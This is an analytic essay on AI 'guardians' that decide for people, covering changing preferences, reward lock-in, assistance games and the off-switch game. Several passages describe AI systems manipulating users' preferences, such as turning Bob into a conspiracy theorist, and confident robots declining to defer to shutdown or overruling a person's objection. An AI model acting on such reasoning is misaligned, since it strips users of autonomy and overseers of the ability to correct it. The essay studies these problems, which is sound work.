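At thirty, Daniel likes being a nurse. At nineteen he had no ranking of nursing and joinery, and if he had chosen for himself he might now want to be a joiner. Even if his guardian knew all of this for certain, it would still have to decide which preferences to serve. That decision also affects how much knowledge guardianship destroys, because a record of what Daniel wanted at nineteen stays accurate while an estimate of what he would have come to want gets worse every year.

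### A model of people whose preferences change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues express this choice mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts over time. The model has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward function that scores every step. The agent tries to maximise its total score.

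Carroll and colleagues add a set of cognitive states. A person's cognitive state, θ, covers everything about her that affects how she judges events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The AI's action, a, can change the person as well as the state of the world, s, so the model specifies

the probability of the next s and θ, given the current s, θ and a

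This model is called a dynamic reward Markov decision process. Any of the reward functions can score any step, even one taken while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, Daniel at nineteen can have a view about how the guardian should treat him at thirty. A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

In their main example, an AI system decides at each step, say each day, whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone turns him back. His scores depend on which of the two he is:

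| Bob's outlook | System shows conspiracy theories | System leaves him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system maximises present satisfaction, scoring each day by Bob's outlook on that day. The first day of conspiracy theories costs 100 points, because the ordinary Bob hates them. Each later day earns 100, because by then he loves them. Over n days the total is

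−100 + 100 × (n − 1)

compared with 10 × n for leaving him alone. Over two days, leaving him alone wins by 20 to 0. Over three days it loses by 30 to 100, and over ten days by 100 to 800. A system that plans more than two days ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he will be satisfied with the result.

Planning further ahead can strengthen this incentive. Carroll and colleagues consider simple cases in which the system can change a person once, permanently. They prove that a system with a long enough planning horizon will always make the change if the changed person would be more satisfied on average than the unchanged person ever could be. A guardian that planned for Daniel's whole life would have a very long horizon.

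Adding up Bob's scores assumes that both outlooks use the same scale. The ordinary Bob could object that he would have said −1,000 instead of −100 if he had known how the system would use the number. But the conspiracy theorist could raise his own scores in reply, and the model has no rule for where this should stop.

Guardianship doesn't have to make present preferences harder to know. In the model of Maria's holidays, the guardian predicted her current taste better when it changed that taste than when it surveyed her and left her alone. If people's interests were whatever they want at the time, the argument about lost knowledge would be weak, because a guardian could stay accurate by creating the wants it expected to find. But then turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist would count as serving his interests, which is hard to believe.

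### Holding a guardian to what people wanted at the start

A designer could instead have the guardian judge everything by the preferences people had when it took over. If the guardian began with excellent knowledge of what Maria wanted, it could keep that knowledge for the rest of her life.

An AI that kept serving the preferences a person had at the start would never let that person change their mind. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, it will keep him one, and if he happens to recover, it will turn him back even though he no longer wants that. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They give the more realistic example of a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he still approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought, and then keeps encouraging those patterns. Relearning the user's preferences periodically might not help, because someone whose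 outlook the system has preserved may ask it to continue.

An AI that serves people's initial preferences can push them into lives they come to dislike. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI assistant motivates him to become one, and he finds that he dislikes the life. The assistant keeps him at it because he originally wanted to be a poet.

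In Daniel's case, a guardian that served only his initial preferences would have no preference between nursing and joinery to serve.

### Eight objectives and their flaws

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give an AI system when people's preferences can change. They find that each can lead to undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be useful.

| What the system maximises | How it can fail |
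|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, by the person's outlook at that moment | It gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction with the whole course of events, by her final outlook | It can ignore every earlier objection |
| Satisfaction by her initial outlook | It locks that outlook in, or pushes her into a life she comes to hate |
| Satisfaction by the outlooks she would have had without the system | It can't help her improve on those outlooks, and may still push her away from them |
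| Satisfaction at each moment, but without altering how her outlook would have changed | It may be able to do little or nothing |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | It is less capable, and can still influence her |
| Satisfaction by one outlook that the designers choose | They may choose badly, and it may still push her away from that outlook |
| Improvements that every outlook she could have would accept | Often the only such policy is to do nothing |

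The "next step" objective fails because some influence takes effect immediately. In one example, a recommender gains by serving clickbait now, although this disillusions users and lowers their satisfaction later.

The last objective in the table, which Carroll and colleagues devised themselves, is the most cautious. It accepts a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every outlook they could have. If several policies pass, the system chooses one that it can't improve under any outlook without making it worse under another. Bob's system has to leave him alone, because the ordinary Bob objects to anything else. A guardian could not enrol Daniel in nursing if doing so might turn him into someone who would rather the guardian had stayed out of his career.

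Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and does not want her AI personal trainer to nudge her. If it nudges her anyway, she becomes energised, is glad it did, and thinks it should nudge her whenever she is tired. Many people who object to what happens to Bob will think that nudging Diana is fine, or at least less bad. But the two cases are mathematically identical, so any formula that uses only these numbers must give the same result for both.

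They reach these conclusions while assuming that the system knows all of a person's possible reward functions and how each action would change them. Daniel's guardian could therefore know every preference he has had or could have had and still not know which to serve. So lost knowledge is only part of the problem. This also weakens the guardian's claim to know Daniel's interests better than he does, since more data about him would not settle which preferences count. A superintelligence might be better than people at moral reasoning too, but a defender of guardianship would have to argue for that separately.

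### Contentment under someone else's rule

When people can't have something, they often stop wanting it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He used the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people unknowingly fit to their limited options. Daniel has an adaptive preference if he decides that joinery is dull because he knows the guardian will never allow it.

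The economist Amartya Sen argued that people deprived for a long time may learn to be content with very little. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he described a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows, although widows were an especially deprived group. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently didn't consider their conditions unhealthy until a government programme taught them otherwise, and then they began to demand better ones.

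A doctor could have checked what the widows said about their health, but nobody can check in the same way whether nursing suits Daniel better than joinery would have. Elster suggested that if a person is free not to satisfy a want, necessity can't have produced it. Daniel's contentment fails this test because his guardian would not let him leave. He may accept nursing without having judged it better than the alternatives, just as employees accept a default savings rate.

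Adaptive preferences can still be sensible. Someone who loses a leg and comes to prefer swimming to running has adapted well, and it would be insulting to treat her love of swimming as a defect. Making Daniel leave a job he enjoys just because he adapted to it would probably harm him too. His contentment may be a good guide to what he should do next and still be weak evidence that the guardian was right to make him a nurse.

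### Whether any preference is free of influence

If contentment under the guardian is weak evidence, the preferences a person would have had without the guardian look like a better standard. But guardianship makes these preferences the hardest to know. In the holiday model, the guardian lost track of what Maria would have wanted even when it still knew her present taste fairly well.

Counterfactual preferences are less obviously part of anyone's interests, because the person does not have them. The philosopher Christoph Fehige argued in 1998 that frustrating a preference is bad, but that creating an extra preference and satisfying it does no good. On his view, not forming a love of joinery did Daniel no harm in itself, because nobody can frustrate a preference that doesn't exist. Giving him a love of nursing and satisfying it also did him no good. However, this view suggests that a guardian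 could do very well by raising people to want almost nothing, which few would accept. Daniel's counterfactual preferences may still matter as evidence of how good his other life would have been.

A defender of guardianship can also object that no preference forms free of influence. Without a guardian, Daniel's father, friends, teachers and favourite websites would have shaped what he wanted. Kanwal and Tran argue that influence on preferences isn't bad in itself and can't be avoided, because anything that structures people's choices makes some actions easier than others and so affects what they come to want. It isn't clear why preferences formed under a kind guardian should count for less than those formed under a domineering father.

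Even doing nothing is hard to define. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues define it as the news service showing ordinary news, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. A guardian in charge of Maria's savings would have the same difficulty, since leaving the money in a current account is also a decision about how to use it.

This objection refutes the idea that preferences count only if nothing has influenced them, but the argument about guardians doesn't depend on that idea. Someone has to be able to test the guardian's claim to know best, and that requires some evidence the guardian does not control. A company's auditor may be biased, but the audit is still better evidence than one the company wrote for itself. Daniel's father may influence him badly, but Daniel's agreement with his father would not be evidence that the guardian had chosen well. If Daniel chose for himself, he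 would also hear from people who disagreed with his father.

This reply shows only that a guardian can't use the preferences it produced to justify producing them. It doesn't show that the preferences Daniel would otherwise have had are better or more authentic than the ones he has. They might be worse if his father would have bullied him into joinery.

### Preferences about one's own preferences

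A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone might enjoy a film but wish she didn't, or dislike exercise but wish she liked it. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that a system can't distinguish welcome changes in a person's preferences from unwelcome ones without knowing the person's meta-preferences. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so he would welcome a recommender giving him a taste for them. They criticise the random-recommender baseline because it leaves out such wishes.

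People also care about how their preferences change. Daniel might be glad to come to care deeply about patients, but not if it happened because the guardian had closed off his other options. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could predict how a recommendation would change a user and ask her permission first, much as film ratings warn viewers what to expect. It could also tell users what it has inferred about their tastes and let them correct it. For example, a user could explain that her apparent love of 1970s musicals doesn't reflect her broader tastes.

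If meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, as Ashton and Franklin believe, a guardian may lose its knowledge of them more slowly. Even a guardian that doesn't let Maria book her own holidays could ask her whether she would like to become more adventurous. But Ashton and Franklin concede that a system might change someone's meta-preferences and then change her other preferences with her apparent approval. They don't know how easy this would be, and their paper reports no experiment.

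Another difficulty is that Daniel may not have formed the relevant meta-preferences at nineteen. Choosing a career might have been how he worked out whether he wanted to become a person who puts security before craft.

Even clear meta-preferences may not settle whether to follow a person's earlier or later request. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Her earlier request was partly about what her future self should be able to do. The assistant has some reason to hold her to that request if she has only given in to temptation, but not if she has reconsidered how much she cares about her diet. A guardian that had spent years changing her views about food would find it hard to tell which had happened.

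### What a wiser Daniel would want

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed that a powerful AI should serve humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. He was writing about humanity as a whole, but the idea also applies to one person. A guardian would then serve the wants Daniel would have under much better conditions for thinking, rather than his present wants or the ones he would have had if he had worked as a joiner.

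How much guardianship degrades knowledge of this depends on where the extrapolation starts. If every version of Daniel would come to want the same things after enough thought, starting with Daniel the nurse or Daniel the joiner would make little difference. If they would end up wanting different things, the guardian's past decisions would affect the result. Those decisions could also affect it through Daniel's idea of the person he wishes he were, which may have changed during his ten years as a nurse.

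Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could learn such preferences in practice. Nobody can put Daniel in the ideal conditions and ask him. To infer his answer from his actual behaviour, the guardian would have to know which of his choices were mistakes, and Carroll and colleagues cite work showing that no method can learn people's biases in general. A superintelligence might guess better than people could, but it would have no idealised Daniel to check its guesses against.

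Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to act where the extrapolations converge. A guardian following this rule could stop Daniel from walking onto an unsafe bridge, but it would have much less justification for choosing his career if equally wise versions of him would disagree about it.

### Goods that do not depend on preference

Some philosophers think that health, friendship and knowledge are good for people whether or not they want them. If these philosophers are right, a guardian can still learn much of what it needs to know after it starts deciding for people. It can measure Maria's blood pressure just as accurately when it plans her meals as when she does, and it can learn which meals are good for her heart without knowing which she would have picked.

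Hedonism, the view that a good life is one that feels good, is an even more direct challenge. For a hedonist, Daniel's enjoyment of nursing is a benefit in itself, however he came to enjoy it. The guardian would still have to estimate how much he would have enjoyed joinery, but his counterfactual preferences would matter only as evidence for that estimate.

The argument about lost knowledge is therefore weakest for goods that don't depend on preference. It is stronger when those goods conflict, as security and interesting work may for Daniel. The guardian still needs to know his preferences if the right balance depends partly on what he cares about. It wouldn't need to know them if the same balance were right for everyone, but that is much less plausible than the claim that health is good for everyone.

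Partly in response to adaptive preferences, Sen and Nussbaum instead judge how well someone's life is going by her capabilities, meaning what she is really able to do and be. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but she could choose to eat. By this standard, a guardian that closes off joinery takes something from Daniel even if he never misses it. The guardian could know this, so the standard gives people a reason to object to guardianship that doesn't depend on the guardian's ignorance.

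Ruan applies a similar idea to an economy with very advanced AI, and defines a thing's value as how much it adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish. Measuring this still requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. But it is probably easier to estimate whether Daniel would have been healthy and able to change jobs than whether he would have loved joinery.

### When people will predictably change their minds

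Sometimes a guardian can foresee that a person's outlook will change without its help. In *Paternalism and Evaluative Shift*, Davies (2017) uses such changes to defend some paternalism without claiming that the person is making a mistake. He borrows the example of a woman who cares far more about her youth than her old age. She spends everything and neglects her health, knowing the harm this will do her later. When she is old, she may reject the values that led her to live this way, rather than only regret how things turned out.

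Mill argued that people know their own feelings and circumstances best. Davies replies that this advantage covers the woman's present values but not the values she will have in forty years. Other people may predict those better, because they have seen many people grow old and change their minds. She could insist that her future self will be wrong, but Davies thinks this is no less arrogant than outsiders insisting that she is wrong now.

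He does not think a person's later values always override earlier ones. The woman is worse off both when others restrict her and when she is old and poor, and he would compare these losses. He concludes that others can be justified in making her save, for instance by withholding some of her earnings until she is old. He extends the argument to cases where a change of outlook is only a risk, if the harm would be serious enough.

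This is a good argument for a guardian that could predict such changes better than anyone, but it does not justify everything the guardian might do. The woman would complain if nobody intervened, and we know that such complaints are likely because we have met old people who did not save. Daniel's approval of nursing, however, arises in the life his guardian chose for him. If a guardian could justify a decision by predicting that the decision would lead the person to approve of it, it could justify almost anything people get used to.

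A guardian that relied on Davies's argument would therefore still need evidence from people it had left alone. It would also do best with measures like compulsory saving, which require little knowledge of what someone will want. The woman can decide at seventy whether to spend the money on travel or a better flat, but Daniel can't recover ten years as a joiner.

### Putting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran call their 2026 proposal constructive alignment. They would have designers stop treating preferences as a fixed target and instead govern how AI systems affect the process by which people form them. On their account, people have several layers of preference: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments to being a certain kind of person, and broad values. They suggest five constraints on a system that interacts with someone over time:

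- It should not create lasting conflict between the layers of her preferences.
- She should endorse the course of events when she looks back on it.
- It should not move her preferences too far or too fast, compared with a baseline.
- It should not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

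The constraint on endorsement is weak by itself because it relies on the person's final outlook, which the system may have shaped. The limit on influence therefore has to provide much of the protection. Designers apply it by measuring the gap at each time between her average preferences under the system and her average preferences under the baseline, adding up the gaps, and keeping the total below a set maximum.

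In the holiday model, Maria's taste would average 0 if she booked for herself. Under a guardian that always books mountains, it averages 2 after the first year, 3.6 after the second and about 4.9 after the third, for a total of about 10.5. A budget of 10 on that total would force the guardian to book something other than mountains before the end of the third year.

However, comparing averages can miss influence. Suppose the guardian tosses a coin once to decide whether to send Maria to the mountains or the beach every year. Before the toss, her expected taste in every future year is 0, the same as if she booked for herself. Influence would be zero under the formula, although after ten years her taste would have moved about nine points in one direction or the other. Designers could detect this influence by comparing the whole range of likely outcomes.

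Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran say it might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They warn that no intervention is an inadequate baseline if, for instance, a person's life already involves addiction or violence, because she may need help to change it. They present their formulas as a sketch and describe such choices as partly moral.

The proposal also depends on knowledge that guardianship tends to destroy. To stay within its budget, Maria's guardian would need to know how her taste would have developed under the baseline, and its estimate gets worse the longer it decides for her. Under the constraint on keeping options open, the guardian would instead have to give Maria more room to choose as it became less certain what she would have wanted.

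## Whether a guardian that needs this knowledge would leave people free

Designers might not have to impose such a constraint. Suppose Maria's guardian cares about her interests and understands that deciding for her hides what she wants. It would have its own reason to hold back, much as a doctor may stop a drug for a month to see whether the patient still needs it. If so, the argument about lost knowledge does not count against a well-designed superintelligence, because it would already have seen the problem and left people free in order to learn from them.

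### What finding out is worth

Suppose the guardian chooses between a choir and a swimming club for Maria's Tuesday evenings. One suits her and is worth 10 a month to her, while the other is worth nothing. The guardian can't observe how satisfied she is, because she thanks it politely for either. It has a 70% chance of guessing correctly which one suits her. If it decides, she can expect 7 a month, or 7N over N months, and it never finds out whether it guessed correctly.

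If it leaves her free, Maria spends a month at each, which brings her 10 in total, and then keeps the one she likes. Over N months she gets

10 + 10 × (N − 2) = 10N − 10

Over three months, the total is 20 if Maria decides for herself and 21 if the guardian decides. Over four months, the totals are 30 and 28, and the difference grows by 3 every month after that. A guardian that expects to look after Maria for years should therefore let her find out for herself.

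This reason becomes weaker as the guardian gets better at guessing. If its guess is right with probability p, freedom is better only when N is greater than 1/(1 − p). That is 10 months for a guardian that is right 90% of the time, and 100 months for one that is right 99% of the time. A guardian that never looked beyond the next month would not leave Maria free, since she can expect only 5 from a month of trying things out. This is awkward for designers, because planning ahead also gave the system in Carroll's example a reason to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

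The guardian also doesn't have to hold back for long. In the third month it sees Maria go back to the choir, and from then on it knows as well as she does which option suits her. If her preference is fixed, the guardian can then decide for her permanently without her losing anything.

The case for leaving her free arises again only if her preferences change. Suppose that every ten months a coin toss decides which option suits her. A guardian that relies on what it learned before will be right half the time, so she can expect 50 from each ten-month block. If she stays free and tries both options again after each toss, she gets 90. Even a guardian that guessed again after each toss, with the same 70% accuracy, would get her only 70.

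But she would also get 90 if the guardian let her choose for three months in every ten, saw what she settled on, and decided for the other seven. If it couldn't tell when her tastes had changed, it would have to let her choose more often. Either way, the guardian in this example has a reason to allow her regular periods of freedom, which is much less than leaving her free all the time.

### A robot that learned when to take over

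In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) let a robot work out its own policy in a similar situation. In the standard multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds and has to divide her plays between finding out which machine pays best and playing that one. In the assistive version, a robot helps her. She sees what each play pays, but the robot sees only which machine she picks. In one variant, the robot starts each round by either picking a machine itself or letting her pick, so it has to give up control to learn anything from her.

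Chan and colleagues trained the robot with simulated people who played 50 rounds on four machines, and it learned to work in three stages. First it played all the machines evenly, so that the person could see what each one paid. Then it let her pick and watched. Finally it took over and played the machine she seemed to like best. It learned the first stage only if its model of people allowed that they might still be learning. Robots that assumed people already knew what they wanted left most of the simulated learners worse off than with no robot.

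So a machine can come to leave people free without anyone telling it that freedom matters. But this one stopped leaving them free once it had the information it needed. The odds on the slot machines never changed, so it had no reason to hand control back.

The simulated people who were easiest to help were not the best choosers. One simple rule is to stay with a machine after a win and switch to another at random after a loss. Someone who follows it alone wastes a share of her plays forever, but the robot can tell from her moves whether each play won. When she only suggested a machine and the robot decided which to play, the pair did almost as well as the best player did alone. A guardian that valued choices only as data would therefore prefer choices that are easy to read, and might have little use for someone who sticks with a difficult job for a year before making up her mind. The simulated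 people follow very simple rules, though, which Chan and colleagues list as a significant limitation.

### Why an uncertain machine defers

Researchers study such problems more generally as assistance games. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives their three principles. The robot's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. A robot that follows these principles sounds much like the guardian that would restrain itself.

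*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this approach to work out when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. A perfectly rational person allows the action only when U is not negative, so by waiting the robot gets the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. Waiting is therefore never worse than the other two options, and it is better whenever U might be either positive or negative.

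*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An AI assistant is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. As far as it knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If it asks, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the assistant is more confident that she would like the hotel and puts the value between −10 and 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. The gain from asking has fallen from 8 to 0.5, and it would be zero if the assistant were certain that she would like the hotel.

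A guardian that starts with excellent knowledge therefore gains little by deferring, even to a perfectly rational person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider people who make mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

σ² × (how strongly her decision responds to U) − |μ| × (the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess)

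The part with σ² is the benefit of her knowledge, and it vanishes as the robot becomes certain. The rest is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. When the robot is nearly certain and the person is unreliable, this loss exceeds the benefit, so the robot goes ahead without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if the robot is uncertain. A superintelligent guardian might consider most adults as unreliable as the toddler.

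Designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt more than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that such a robot defers more but is less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more options.

Neth shows that a small chance of a misleading answer can stop a confident machine from deferring. Suppose Alice's answer misrepresents what she wants with probability ε, because she misspeaks, lies or deceives herself. In the example with the more confident assistant, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than 40 once ε is above about 1.2%. Neth accepts that ignoring such an unreliable answer is reasonable if the assistant's initial beliefs about Alice are sensible. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers would not need to specify her preferences correctly, and getting the assistant's initial beliefs right may be just as hard.

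He also points out that deferring is different from learning. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, a rational agent can't expect to do worse by getting free information before it decides. His proof covers an agent that gets the information and then decides for itself, whereas an assistant that defers has to do what Alice tells it. A machine that benefits from information therefore has a reason to ask her, but may still have a reason to book the hotel after she says no.

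In the off-switch game, Alice already knows how much she would like the hotel. Maria may not prefer the choir until she has tried both evenings and made up her mind, so her guardian can't learn her preference just by asking her beforehand. That is a better reason to let her choose than any in the off-switch game, but it doesn't give the guardian a reason to respect her choice once it has learned what she prefers.

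Another limitation, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that the person is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them and then decide. Digital twins, brain scans and simulated lives could be such sources. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* that earlier work on the problem assumed that humans know everything the AI knows. If Maria's guardian has read a safety report about the swimming pool and she hasn't, it may attribute her objection to ignorance.

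### Reserving choices, sampling and exploring

If the guardian's uncertainty is an unreliable protection, designers could forbid the guardian in advance to make some choices, such as people's friends, hobbies or where they live. This protection would not weaken as the guardian grew more confident, and people would go on forming preferences in those parts of their lives. Daniel's choice of flat would show how much rent he will pay to live near his friends, which reveals something about how he weighs money against company but much less about what he thinks of night shifts.

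A guardian can most safely leave people the choices in which mistakes do little harm, but it most needs to know their preferences about work, money and marriage. The choices left to people are also hard to separate from the ones the guardian makes. A guardian that picks Daniel's job and salary has already largely determined where he can live.

A guardian could also leave a random sample of people free in everything and learn from them. Websites do something similar on a small scale. In 2010, Lihong Li and colleagues described how Yahoo chose news stories for its front page. The site tried out stories on a small share of visitors, used their clicks to estimate each story's popularity, and showed everyone else the stories that did best.

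That works for news because a visitor can enjoy a story without having taken part in the test. With careers, a sample of free choosers could tell the guardian how many young men like Daniel come to prefer joinery, but it would not form Daniel's own preferences. The guardian would also have to wait ten years to learn what people want after running their own careers for that long. Someone would also have to explain to Daniel why a lottery assigned him a guardian and left his neighbour free.

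Giving everyone some free years in turn would be fairer, and each person would form some preferences of their own. But people would start those years with the job, friends and habits the guardian had arranged, much as users who switched off X's algorithm kept following the accounts they had followed while it was on.

Recommender systems also explore. Li and colleagues' method for Yahoo gave extra weight to stories whose appeal was uncertain. Maria's guardian could explore by booking her a beach holiday now and then, but she can't skip the holiday the way she could skip a news story. She may learn something about beaches from the trip, but if the guardian can't observe her satisfaction, it learns nothing until it lets her book a trip herself. Chan's robot likewise benefited from its opening stage only because it let the person choose afterwards.

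### Choice engines and the choosers they learn from

Sunstein's choice engines would leave the choice with the user. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) gives the example of someone who asks for a laptop under $1,200 and under three pounds and gets a set of options.

These engines can be more or less paternalistic. One for retirement plans might just offer a menu of suitable options. A moderately paternalistic engine would make high-fee plans harder to choose, for example by adding extra clicks or asking the employee whether she is sure. A highly paternalistic one might let her pick only the plan it rates best for her, which would make it an AI guardian for her pension. Sunstein favours giving people a lot of freedom because they care about different things.

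If Maria can opt out, the engine learns something about what she wants whenever she does. It learns less when she stays, as the Afghan savings accounts showed. Obstacles distort the evidence further. If opting out takes ten minutes, only people who object strongly will do it, so the engine will miss milder objections. And as the Cosmos Institute essay argues, the freedom to opt out means less to someone who is out of practice at judging her options.

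Sunstein's approach also depends on other people choosing freely. He suggests that an engine could give a shopper either brief or detailed advice by default, depending on which she would choose if she were informed and free of bias. Nobody can observe that choice directly. In *Hayekian behavioral economics*, Sunstein describes a way to estimate what people would choose under good conditions, by asking what these groups actually choose:

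- consistent choosers, whom irrelevant details don't sway
- informed choosers
- active choosers, who make a decision instead of leaving it to a default
- people free of biases such as giving too little weight to the future
- people who pay attention to everything relevant, not just a few features

This could work well for cars and refrigerators, because plenty of people still choose them and an engine can calculate the running costs. It would get harder if most people followed their engines without much thought, because fewer active choosers would be left to learn from, and the informed ones might have got their information from an engine. If guardians decided for nearly everyone, the approach would need a sample of people without guardians.

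Critics have other objections to the approach. Sugden (2023) argues in *How Hayekian is Sunstein's behavioral economics?* that it relies on a view of rationality that Hayek consistently criticised, and Rizzo and Whitman titled their reply *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*. The difficulty for Daniel is that an informed, active chooser of careers has better information than he does, and also has preferences that she formed by choosing and he lacks.

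### When a guardian would stop holding back

A guardian that needs information has no reason to let people find out for themselves when a mistake could be fatal. Suppose one of two mushrooms is deadly. Someone who tries both is certain to eat the deadly one, but her risk falls to 30% if a guardian with a 70% chance of guessing right chooses for her.

High stakes can also be a reason for the guardian to defer, when its own action can't be undone. Neth discusses Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A confident enough machine might go ahead without asking, although this is when people would most want it to ask. Neth also counts permanent changes to people's preferences among the irreversible things an AI might do. Making Daniel a nurse for ten years could be a small example.

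Large decisions also leave little time to benefit from what people learn. If a fair trial of a career takes ten years, Daniel has about four such periods in his working life. With the numbers from Maria's Tuesday evenings, he would get 30 if he chose freely and 28 if the guardian decided. A guardian that was right 80% of the time instead of 70% would get him 32. Shorter trials help, and he may learn a lot from a week in a workshop. But the preferences that depend most on choosing are probably about large, slow decisions like this one, where a guardian has the least to gain by waiting.

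A guardian that valued freedom only as a source of data might also prefer that people stopped changing. After each coin toss, Maria loses 10 out of a possible 100 while she finds out what suits her now. Keeping her tastes fixed would get her the full 100, so the guardian has a reason to try, perhaps by making sure all her friends are in the choir. If her tastes change because she makes choices, deciding for her might be enough to keep them fixed. Neth notes that a working off switch would not remove an AI's incentive to change people's preferences.

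A stronger version of the hopeful view relies on what people already want. Many want to work out for themselves what to value, even though they can't yet say what they will decide. An AI that serves what people want would serve this wish too and let their preferences develop, even if it could get the information their freedom provides from a sample or by simulating their lives. It would not keep Maria's tastes fixed, because she doesn't want that.

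A person's wish to run her own life is a better reason for a guardian to restrain itself than curiosity, but it doesn't apply to someone who would be relieved to have her career picked for her. Maria's wish might also fade after the guardian had run her life for ten years, and the guardian could then treat her contentment as permission to continue.

To prevent that, designers could have the guardian keep serving the wish Maria had at the start. This would be a form of reward lock-in, but it would leave her free to change her mind about almost everything else. The hard case would be if she chose freely for years and then asked the guardian to take over for good.
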